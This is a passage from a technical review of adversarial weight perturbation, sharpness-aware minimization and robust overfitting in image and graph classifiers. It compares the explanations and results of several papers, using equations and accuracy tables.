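One ascent step does not reliably find the worst weight change. Foret and colleagues trained Wide ResNets using one to five steps and repeated each experiment 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness found at the end of training rose from 0.17 with one step to 2.26 with five, but test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, using several steps lowered the error by only about 0.1 points. Extra steps also hardly changed robustness in AWP's ablation, so a better search for the worst weight change does not necessarily produce a better network.

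Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that a gradient computed at the worst nearby point need not reduce the loss at that point when it is applied to the original weights. They argue that it helps because it points from the original weights towards the high-loss region more accurately than the original gradient does, so a step the opposite way moves more directly away from that region. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the loss at a large distance is highest along the second weight. That direction accounts for half of the squared length of the original gradient, $(1,1)$, and 74% of the squared length of the gradient after the perturbation, $(1.007,\,1.707)$.

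Chen and Zhou prove a version of this claim for a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every direction, at distances long enough for curvature to matter more than slope. Neural network losses do not generally have this shape. Chen and Zhou's plots from training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 support the claim, but they also show that the gradient's direction is often inaccurate and that its accuracy varies during training.

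More steps can make the direction worse because the uphill path bends. The gradient at the end of the path may point towards high loss from there, but towards a fairly flat region when applied to the original weights. Chen and Zhou show this only on an artificial function of two variables, so it is a possible explanation for multi-step SAM's weak results. Their method, XSAM, tests several directions between the perturbation and the final gradient and uses the one with the highest loss at a fixed distance. It retests them only occasionally, so training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs takes 2.39 hours, compared with 2.35 for SAM.

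## What weight perturbation changes during training

AWP alters each update only slightly, yet over a full training run it narrows the gap and removes most of the late decline in test robustness. The two main explanations are that AWP keeps the curvature of the robust loss low after the learning rate drops, when curvature would otherwise grow, and that it simply stops the network from fitting its training images closely.

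In *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, Xu and Zhang (2024) proposed a single index built from each layer's weight norm and Hessian trace. In a paper for the August 2026 UAI conference, they develop the curvature explanation by instead tracking the distribution of the weights throughout training.

### Training as a noisy dynamical system

Each update uses a small batch of images, so its gradient differs randomly from the gradient on the full training set. If we repeated the run many times with different batches, the weights at a given epoch would vary between runs. Xu and Zhang derive formulas for the centre and spread of this distribution of weights.

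Their training method is gradient descent with momentum. The program keeps a running sum $u$ of past gradients, shrinks it by a factor $\mu$ at every step, and moves the weights along it:

$$u\leftarrow\mu u+\nabla\rho(w)+\text{noise},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is usually 0.9. If the robust loss is roughly quadratic near some reference weights $\tilde w$, the problem splits into a separate one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Along the $i$-th eigenvector the curvature is $\lambda_i$, the gradient noise has variance $s_i$, and the weights have variance $\sigma_i^2$. (The paper writes the noise variance as $\gamma_i$, but $\gamma$ already stands for AWP's perturbation size.)

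A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average robust test loss of the cloud:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_{\text{test}}(w)]\le\rho(\tilde w)+\Big(g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\Big)+\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_i\ln\sigma_i^2+\text{other terms}.$$

Three parts of it change during training:

- The bias, in brackets, is the change in training loss between the reference weights and the centre of the cloud. Here $g$ is the gradient at $\tilde w$ and $\Delta$ is the distance to the centre.
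- The curvature-weighted variance, $\tfrac12\sum\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, is the average rise in loss because the weights scatter around that centre.
- The entropy term, with the logarithms, comes from the KL divergence. It grows as the cloud contracts, because tightly concentrated weights differ more from a broad prior. The constant $b$ is about 224 in the experiments, the square root of the number of training images.

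### The limit on curvature

Without momentum or noise, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier is $-9$, so the weights jump back and forth over the minimum and land further away each time. With a learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier is 0, and a single step reaches the minimum. In general the distance shrinks only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. Momentum partly cancels the back-and-forth movement and raises the limit to

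$$\lambda<\frac{2(1+\mu)}{\eta}.$$

With a momentum of 0.9, the largest stable curvature is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Training at a high learning rate therefore cannot settle in a sharp region, and each tenfold drop in the learning rate allows it to settle in regions up to ten times as sharp.

These figures are too high for training with small batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses why, in ordinary training, small batches keep the largest eigenvalue of the full training loss below the classical limit. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) measured the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. It settled near $2(1+\mu)/\eta$ with large batches and near $2(1-\mu)/\eta$ with small ones. The lower level is 2, 20 and 200 at the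 three learning rates. They place much practical CIFAR-10 training between the two levels. Their experiments used squared loss and no attacks, so the exact levels may differ in adversarial training. But both levels are inversely proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate tenfold still allows ten times the curvature.

### Why robustness jumps and then declines

Xu and Zhang use the limit to explain how a training run usually proceeds. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights scatter widely and training cannot enter sharp regions, so the robust loss levels off. When the rate drops to 0.01, the curvature and gradient noise are at first unchanged, but the smaller steps reduce the spread of the weights. The variance term falls roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the entropy term rises only with its logarithm, and test robustness jumps. Training then moves into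 sharper regions to reduce the robust loss further, the variance term grows again, and test robustness declines.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, trained for 200 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. In plain adversarial training, the top Hessian eigenvalues and the gradient noise were small before the first drop. Between epochs 100 and 150, the eigenvalues rose about fourfold and the noise about twofold, while robust training loss fell and robust test error rose. The eigenvalues kept rising at the lowest learning rate.

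AWP, with a perturbation size of 0.01, limited the growth of both the eigenvalues and the noise, and the robust training loss stayed high. Xu and Zhang think AWP penalises curvature too much, including in directions the network needs to fit robust features, and suggest a more selective penalty.

In ordinary training, by contrast, the eigenvalues rose at a learning rate of 0.01 but fell almost to zero at 0.001, even though the stability limit was highest at that rate. A high limit therefore allows sharpness but does not cause it. Cross-entropy loss should produce this fall once a network fits its images with great confidence.

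Xu and Zhang offer a reason why the loss stays sharp under adversarial training. For small attacks, the robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the average length of the input gradient. Differentiating the added part twice with respect to the weights gives a term that is never negative, so this term can only add curvature. The argument is persuasive for attacks with an L2 limit, but the main experiments use an L∞ limit, for which the corresponding term in their derivation covers only input values whose gradient is exactly zero. The measured eigenvalues are therefore better evidence here than the proof.

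### How much of the rise comes from curvature

If the learning rate stays fixed for long enough, the cloud stops changing and its variance along each eigenvector is

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\mu}\right)}.$$

The curvature $\lambda_i$ is in the denominator because a steeper valley pulls the weights back harder. Multiplying by $\tfrac12\lambda_i$ to get the variance term cancels it. Writing $\lambda_{\text{lim}}$ for the stability limit,

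$$\tfrac12\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,s_i}{4(1-\mu)\,(1-\lambda_i/\lambda_{\text{lim}})}.$$

Curvature now affects the term only through its ratio to the limit. When curvature is far below the limit, it has almost no effect, and the term is proportional to the learning rate times the noise.

Suppose that just before the first drop, one direction has a noise variance of 1 and a curvature of 19, which is half the limit at that learning rate. With the fourfold and twofold increases that Xu and Zhang measured, the formula gives the following values.

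| Stage | Learning rate | Curvature | Noise variance | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 0.500 |
| After the drop, once the cloud has contracted | 0.01 | 19 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Only the curvature has risen | 0.01 | 76 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Only the noise has risen | 0.01 | 19 | 2 | 0.053 |
| Both have risen | 0.01 | 76 | 2 | 0.063 |
| After the second drop | 0.001 | 76 | 2 | 0.005 |

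The fourfold rise in curvature adds 19% to the variance term, while the twofold rise in noise doubles it. Even if the curvature had already reached 38 before the first drop, quadrupling it would add only 50% to the term. If it had been near 2, as Andreyev and colleagues' small-batch formula gives, quadrupling it would add less than 2%. Under Xu and Zhang's formula, most of the rise therefore comes from gradient noise.

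Curvature could still matter indirectly, by increasing the noise. Xu and Zhang found that the noise was concentrated along the sharpest directions, and that AWP reduced both the noise and the curvature. But their experiment with batch sizes makes it harder to attribute the decline in test robustness to noise. Larger batches greatly reduced the noise and left the curvature similar, which should have reduced the variance term, yet test robustness declined more. They attribute the larger decline to the entropy term, which grows as the cloud contracts. In their account of the main experiment, however, the entropy term is roughly constant between learning-rate drops, and the variance term drives the decline.

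The second drop cuts the variance term about twelvefold in the example, and Xu and Zhang's estimates also fall sharply at epoch 150. But test robustness declined further in the final stage. If the variance term controlled test robustness, there should have been a second lasting improvement.

Another problem with the argument is that these measurements do not make the bound predict a widening gap between training and test loss. The bias and variance terms, added to the loss at the reference weights, estimate the cloud's average *training* loss. Only the KL terms separate test loss from training loss. Training loss fell throughout overfitting, while the entropy term stayed roughly constant and the other KL terms were much smaller. The variance term rises along with test error, but the theorem does not establish that one causes the other.

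### The assumptions behind the measurements

Xu and Zhang did not measure the spread of the weights over repeated runs. They estimated the curvature and noise at each epoch and calculated the spread from their formulas, so the variance curve follows the noise largely by construction. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is quadratic around the reference weights and curves upwards in every direction. Where a leading eigenvalue was negative, they left that direction out of the stationary calculation.
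- The Hessian and the noise covariance commute, which means they share a set of eigenvectors. This held approximately in adversarial training and AWP, but less well late in ordinary training.
- The learning rate, curvature and noise stay constant over short windows. Immediately after a drop, Xu and Zhang follow the contracting cloud step by step instead of using the stationary formula.
- The 20 sharpest directions represent the whole network. Xu and Zhang estimated these directions from 128 batches per epoch.

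The last assumption is the most doubtful at a learning-rate drop. Xu and Zhang prove that 20 directions capture the changes in the entropy term if the variances in all the others hardly change. But the learning rate appears in the variance formula for every direction. A tenfold contraction raises the entropy term by about 0.005 per direction, or 0.1 for 20 directions, but the total would be about 57,000 if all 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 contracted equally. The claim that the falling variance outweighs the rising entropy term is therefore safe only within the chosen directions. Xu and Zhang present the partial sums as a guide to trends, not as values of the full bound.

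The same broad pattern appeared in other settings, including TRADES, a Wide ResNet and higher-resolution photographs. Curvature and noise were larger on CIFAR-100, where overfitting was more pronounced, and smaller on SVHN. They also grew as the attack limit increased. These results make the association between curvature, noise and overfitting more credible, but harder training sets and stronger attacks also change what the network has to memorise.

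### A lower learning rate also helps the network memorise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, varied the size and timing of the learning-rate drop. Test robustness began to decline immediately after the drop, whichever epoch they chose for it, and larger drops caused more overfitting. Test robustness did not decline by the end of the run if they left the drop out. A drop is probably not necessary for overfitting, though, since Dong and colleagues saw robust test error rise at a fixed learning rate in much longer runs.

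Wang and colleagues explain this by treating adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. The game reaches a balance at a high learning rate because the trainer cannot fit the fine patterns that the attacker adds, but a lower learning rate lets the trainer fit them. To test this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Checkpoints trained without a learning rate drop classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly, while checkpoints from after a drop classified most of them correctly.

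Wang and colleagues' explanation also predicts which mistakes should follow. Suppose an attack makes the network mistake a training image of a cat for a dog. After the drop, the network memorises the image as a cat, and so learns to associate a faint dog-like pattern with the label "cat". An attacker can then use dog-like patterns to make the network classify a test image of a dog as a cat. They found that the more often training images of one class were mistaken for another before the drop, the more the opposite mistake increased on test images afterwards. Without a drop, there was almost no such correlation. The curvature explanation doesn't predict which classes the network will confuse, so this result is specific evidence for memorisation.

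### AWP as a limit on fitting

On this view, AWP works because the network has to classify its training images correctly even after a harmful change to its weights. This makes a very low training loss hard to reach and reduces memorisation, and the flatter loss could be a by-product.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, looked for the training images responsible for overfitting. They adversarially trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their loss under attack. Removing images with a high loss at epoch 100 did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing images with a low loss from the start of training did. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped.

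This result and that of Liu and colleagues, who blamed hard images, may describe the same late fitting, even though they appear to conflict. An image that the network fits only after the drop was relatively hard before it.

Discarding low-loss images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues kept them and tried two ways of raising their loss when it fell below 1.5. Loss scaling multiplies each such image's loss to bring it up to 1.5, which also enlarges its gradient. Selective weight perturbation works like AWP, but chooses the weight change to raise the loss on these images only. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

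| Training, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |
| Selective weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Selective perturbation did slightly better than AWP under AutoAttack. So the weight change does not need to target images that the network has not yet fitted, and the benefit seems to come from those it has. Raising the threshold above 1.5 reduced robustness and could make training collapse, which suggests that the network must still fit the training images to some extent.

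*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) examined how closely a ResNet-18 fits its training set under selective perturbation. At epoch 200, only about 20% of training images had a loss below 0.5, and the average probability of the correct class was about 0.4. When the researchers added the ordinary loss on unattacked images, the network fitted more images closely, and its robust accuracy fell.

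Loss scaling shows that reducing overfitting does not necessarily improve robustness. It almost eliminated the decline after the best checkpoint, but robustness under AutoAttack was about 20 points below that of plain adversarial training at its best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of networks trained this way to attacks that rescale the class scores. Loss scaling is also not a clean test of the fitting explanation, because enlarging an image's gradient pushes the network harder to lower its loss on that image, and prevents a close fit only if the larger steps overshoot.

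Selective perturbation is also consistent with both explanations, because it flattens the loss on the same images that it stops the network from fitting.

### Networks that fit their training data equally well

Stutz and colleagues favour flatness as an explanation but also say that popular variants of adversarial training avoid overfitting through regularisation that prevents convergence on the training examples. Their figures for AWP fit this description. AWP ended with a robust training error of 43.1%, compared with 10.7% for plain adversarial training, and a robust test error of 54.3%, compared with 62.8%. Plain adversarial training stopped at its best checkpoint had a robust test error of 54.6%, almost the same as AWP's.

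Five other networks in the study had a training error within five points of AWP's. Self-supervision adds a task that needs no labels, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find wide regions of low loss.

| Method | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Weight clipping | 39.0 | 56.5 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
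| Additional unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Self-supervision | 45.0 | 57.1 | 0.33 | 2.63 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 54.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Test error varies by almost ten points, so fit to the training set cannot fully explain the differences. Average-case flatness does not explain them, because the flattest network has the highest test error and the least flat one has the second lowest. Worst-case flatness explains them somewhat better, but AWP and self-supervision are almost equally flat by both measures and still differ by 2.8 points in test error. A difference of that size is uncertain with 1,000 test images, and the methods vary in much more than fit and flatness.

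A better experiment would compare AWP with plain adversarial training at the same robust training loss. Plain training passes through AWP's final loss, but it may do so at a different learning rate. Experimenters could instead hold plain training at that loss, for example by reversing the update whenever the loss falls below a chosen floor, so that both runs could use the same learning-rate schedule and attack. If AWP works only by limiting how closely the network fits the training data, the two networks should be equally robust on test images, even if one is sharper. If flatness has an effect of its own, the AWP network should be more robust.

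Xu and Zhang, Yu and colleagues, and Stutz and colleagues do not report this comparison. Xu and Zhang plot training losses for both methods, but they evaluated plain adversarial training with ten PGD steps and AWP with twenty, so even those curves are not strictly comparable. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared networks with nearly equal robust training loss and found little or no tendency for the flatter ones to have a smaller gap. That favours the fitting explanation, but they pooled AWP with many other training settings and did not isolate its effect.

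## Other methods that flatten the robust loss

Weight averaging is an older and simpler way to look for flatter regions, and unlike AWP it doesn't need an extra gradient for every update. Some later methods compute AWP's perturbation from selected images or apply it to selected layers, and others replace it with a penalty.

### Averaging the weights

The program trains the weights $w$ as usual and keeps a running average $\bar w$ beside them. After each step it sets

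$$\bar w\leftarrow\tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w,$$

and it uses $\bar w$ as the final model. The decay rate $\tau$ is commonly 0.995, according to *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022). On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, an epoch has 391 steps, so weights from before the latest epoch make up only 14% of the average.

Averaging the weights should help because they keep jumping around the bottom of a valley of the loss. In a quadratic valley, this scatter raises the average loss along each direction by half the curvature times the variance of the weights in that direction. Averaging with $\tau=0.995$ would cut the variance about 400-fold if successive weights were independent, but they are strongly correlated, so the real reduction is smaller.

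Averaging the weights reduces their scatter, which lowers the loss but does not necessarily find a flatter point, since a quadratic valley has the same curvature everywhere. Averaging finds a flatter point only if the valley is lopsided. When one side is steep and the other gentle, the weights are more often on the gentle side, so their average lies there.

*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) goes further and frequently replaces the training weights with the average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined averaging with knowledge distillation. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes distillation as smoothing the class scores and averaging as smoothing the weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' best ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 52.14% accuracy under PGD-20 and 49.44% under AutoAttack, as quoted in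 *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023). The AutoAttack figure is about 1.5 points above Yu and colleagues' result for plain adversarial training with a similar network and 0.5 below their result for AWP.

It is unclear how much of that result comes from averaging. Dong and colleagues found that, with well-chosen settings, distillation from an adversarially trained teacher can reduce robust overfitting without averaging. They also point out that Chen, Zhang and colleagues started averaging at the first learning-rate drop, exactly when overfitting begins, and that the benefit may depend strongly on the starting epoch and on $\tau$.

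Averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) tracked an averaged model under 40-step PGD and found that its robust accuracy also declined after the learning rate dropped. A short-memory average follows the training weights, even when they overfit. But averaging still improved robustness when extra images from an external collection removed the overfitting, so at least part of its benefit must come from something other than preventing overfitting. Reduced scatter is a good candidate, because the weights scatter whether or not the network overfits.

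### Choosing which images shape the perturbation

AWP moves the weights along the gradient of the average loss, and images that the network gets wrong dominate that gradient. With two classes, an image's contribution is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. An image with $p=0.1$ therefore counts nine times as much as one with $p=0.9$, other things being equal. But the selective perturbation experiments suggested that AWP's benefit comes from images the network has already fitted.

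The same group developed this idea in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022). They first found that large weight perturbations reduced adversarial robustness, and they suggest that the network was using up capacity to withstand the weight changes. They then grouped attacked CIFAR-10 images by loss and trained PreActResNet-18 networks, varying which group AWP used to compute its perturbation. The resulting method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), computes the perturbation only from images whose loss is below a threshold.

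The weight perturbation in Jiang and Chiang's *Geometry-Aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2024) emphasises images that lie near the decision boundary but still have a low loss under attack. The idea comes from GAIRAT, which weights images in the training loss by how hard they are to attack. GAIRAT scored 63.28% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but 29.99% under AutoAttack. Jiang and Chiang attribute this weakness to a sharp minimum and report that adding AWP made the result flatter and more robust against other attacks. The 33-point drop could also come from gradient masking, so their diagnosis is uncertain.

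They compared the weight perturbation methods under AutoAttack. The figures below are for the L∞ limit.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.67 | 27.71 | 50.23 |
| AWP | 54.64 | 29.99 | 55.83 |
| Selective perturbation | 53.45 | 29.49 | 53.47 |
| RWP | 55.53 | 30.30 | 54.28 |
| Geometry-aware perturbation | 56.28 | 30.91 | 56.01 |

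AWP accounts for most of the improvement. It gains 2.3 to 5.6 points over plain adversarial training, and the geometry-aware version adds another 0.2 to 1.6. In one experiment, however, the geometry-aware version scored 50.01%, slightly below AWP's 50.16%, while plain adversarial training scored 47.00%.

The ranking of the variants also changes between datasets and papers. Selective perturbation loses to AWP on all three datasets here, but it beat AWP by 0.8 points in Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. RWP beats AWP on two datasets and loses by 1.6 points on SVHN. Jiang and Chiang also tried four ways of scoring the images' importance, which gave between 55.19% and 56.28% on CIFAR-10, a spread about as large as most of the differences between methods.

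### Penalising correlated weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, leave the weights where they are and add a penalty to the loss. Their method, S2O, starts from the PAC-Bayes argument, in which random noise surrounds the trained weights. Earlier bounds assume that the noise in each weight is independent. Jin and colleagues let weights in the same layer vary together, and obtain a bound that contains the term

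$$-\sum_l\ln\det R_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the matrix of correlations between the weights in layer $l$. For two weights with correlation $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. The term is 0 when they are independent and 1.66 when $c=0.9$, so strong correlations loosen the bound.

The full matrix is too large to compute, so S2O approximates it in three steps:

1. It treats the weights as a Gaussian cloud whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian.
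2. It approximates each layer's Hessian by a product of two smaller matrices, one of which records how the layer's inputs vary together.
3. It inverts that matrix, rescales the result so that its diagonal entries are 1, and penalises the sum of its squared entries. It does this for both unattacked and attacked images.

The program then adds $\alpha$ times the gradient of this penalty to the usual adversarial training gradient.

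The rescaling removes the size of the curvature, so the penalty would be the same if every entry of the Hessian were ten times as large. S2O therefore does not penalise sharpness directly, although its justification resembles AWP's. Jin and colleagues prove that a lower penalty tightens the bound when all the correlations in a layer are equal, and rely on simulations for other cases.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different penalty strengths and measured the gap under PGD-20.

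| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Training accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | Test accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | Gap (points) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

Up to $\alpha=0.1$ the gap narrows mainly because test accuracy rises. Between 0.1 and 0.3 it narrows further only because training accuracy falls faster than test accuracy. At 0.3 the gap is smallest, but the network is less robust under AutoAttack than without the penalty, even though its accuracy under PGD-20 is still 1.5 points higher.

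The two attacks also give conflicting results when S2O is combined with AWP. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and AWP, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4%. On a Wide ResNet, it raised PGD-20 accuracy from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%. Without AWP, S2O improved TRADES under AutoAttack by 0.9 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.4 on the Wide ResNet, less than half of what AWP added in the same experiments. S2O lengthened each epoch of plain adversarial training on the ResNet-18 by about 19%. The 2026 version, *S2O*, keeps the argument about dependent weights and again reports gains alone and combined with other methods.

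### Random noise as a penalty

Training with random weight changes did not help in the original comparison with AWP, but random noise can also define a penalty. Jin and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper. They start from TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on an unattacked image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. Adding a small random change $u$ to the weights changes both outputs, approximately by

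$$\nabla f_w(x)^\top u\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla f_w(x')^\top u.$$

The new penalty is large when these two changes differ, so the method trains the network to respond to weight noise the same way whether or not the image is under attack. Another term does the same for second derivatives.

The derivation is heuristic because it splits one loss into a sum of separate losses using an inequality that convexity alone does not justify. For example, squaring is convex, but $(1+1)^2$ is larger than $1^2+1^2$. The main evidence for flatness is also indirect, because the loss plots in the body of the paper show the effect of changing the image, not the weights.

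The AutoAttack results are nevertheless encouraging. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, the penalties raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.2% for TRADES, and from 56.2% to 57.4% for TRADES with AWP. On a PreActResNet-18, ten versions scored between 48.2% and 50.3%, with no steady trend as the penalty grew stronger. (The paper's text gives the best figure as 50.8%, but the table has 50.3%.) The method lengthened each epoch by 42% and roughly doubled the memory needed, so it adds much more overhead than AWP.

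### Truncated perturbation for graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022) applied AWP to these models in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. They trained on unattacked graphs, so the method is closer to SAM than to AWP's original form. Ordinary AWP failed when its relative perturbation size $\gamma$ was large.

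They attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. If each of two layers can grow by a factor of $1+\gamma$, then with $\gamma=2.5$ the class scores can grow 12-fold. The softmax function then gives nearly all the probability to one class, and its gradient almost disappears. Their remedy has two parts. Truncation leaves the last layer unperturbed. Weighting mixes the perturbed loss with the ordinary one:

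$$\lambda\,L(w+v)+(1-\lambda)\,L(w).$$

The table shows accuracy on Cora, a citation network, for a two-layer model that reaches 84.14% without any perturbation.

| Perturbation | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 84.23 | 41.19 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| Truncated only | 84.23 | 82.45 | 60.29 | 29.51 |
| Weighted only, $\lambda=0.5$ | 84.20 | 84.63 | 84.32 | 83.98 |
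| Both, $\lambda=0.7$ | 84.15 | 85.00 | 85.16 | 84.99 |

Weighting matters more than truncation, and there is a simpler reason than vanishing gradients. At $\gamma=1$, the allowed changes include $v=-w$, which erases a layer, so no weights can bring the exact worst-case loss below the loss of a network that ignores its input. Weighting removes this problem because the ordinary loss still falls as the network's answers improve, but truncation doesn't, because erasing the first layer is enough to make the network ignore its input. A single gradient step may not find $v=-w$, so vanishing gradients may also contribute.

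For image classifiers, AWP works best with $\gamma$ around 0.005, which is far too small to erase a layer, so the remedy is specific to settings that benefit from very large perturbations. On Cora, the combined method also improved accuracy under a PGD attack that altered the graph with a budget of 5%. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 81.0% for attacks on the finished model and from 81.3% to 82.7% for attacks on the training data. Each figure averages 200 runs, so these small gains are more reliable than most in this field.

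### SAM without adversarial training

All the image methods above train on attacked images. SAM does not, but *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* reports that SAM alone makes networks more robust. The argument is again that changing a layer's input can have the same effect as changing its weights, so a network that withstands one should partly withstand the other. The earlier objection, that an attacker can attack each image separately, applies here too.

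The paper supports the argument with a toy problem. One feature matches the label with probability $p$, and no small attack can reverse it. The other $n$ features have variance 1 and a small mean $a$ in the direction of the label, so an attacker can reverse them easily. Let $Q$ be the weight on the reliable feature divided by the total weight on the rest. Ordinary training gives

$$Q=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2na}.$$

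Adversarial training with limit $\epsilon$ replaces $a$ with $a-\epsilon$, so a limit of $a/2$ doubles $Q$. For SAM with a small radius $r$, the paper finds that $Q$ rises by a fraction $\tfrac23r^2$. But one step of the proof mistakenly uses $e^{-w^2}$ instead of $e^{-w^2/2n}$, and correcting it reduces the rise to $r^2/(3n)$. With 100 weak features and a radius of 0.1, SAM increases $Q$ by only 0.003%. The effect is in the right direction but is far too small in this model to explain the experiments.

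Those experiments show a large improvement against weak attacks. The figures below are for a PreActResNet-18, with AutoAttack's perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 32/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unattacked (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, unattacked (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
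| Adversarial training, L∞ limit 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

SAM gains 14 to 20 points of robustness without losing ordinary accuracy. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain. (The paper's headline comparison for CIFAR-100 starts from 3.4%, the result for the Adam optimiser, which makes the gain look larger than it does against SGD.)

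The attack is very small, however. A length of 32/255 is about 0.13, while changing every input value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The paper's L∞ attacks on these networks have a limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. PGD at that limit cut the SAM network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 points, from 94.7% to 56.4%, and the adversarially trained network's by fewer than three. If the SAM network's accuracy continued to fall at the same rate, it would reach zero at about 2.5/255. This extrapolation suggests that the network would have little or no accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

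SAM is not an obvious substitute for adversarial training, even against weak attacks. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 reached 58.6% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test and 72.1% on unattacked images. SAM with a radius of 0.5 reached 30.1% and 77.8%. Adversarial training was therefore 28.5 points more accurate under attack and 5.7 points less accurate on unattacked images. SAM takes much less compute to train because it skips the attack on the images.

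The size of SAM's benefit also depends on the details of the attack. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same SAM radius. They took the attack's step size from the published code because the original paper does not state it, and measured 64.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 PGD, compared with 58.6% in the original paper.

### Protecting a network whose weights will change

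Analog chips can run neural networks with little energy, but they store the weights as physical quantities that drift and contain errors. *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, from February 2026, studies how to train networks to withstand such changes to their weights. This goal differs from adversarial robustness because the weights change in use while the images are unaltered. An adversarially trained classifier normally runs with its weights intact, so flatness matters only if it helps on attacked images.

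The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with random weight noise or with SAM, then added noise to the finished weights in proportion to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives the best accuracy for each method over the perturbation sizes they tried.

| Noise in the finished weights | Ordinary training (%) | Random noise in training (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 78.96 | 81.15 |
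| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

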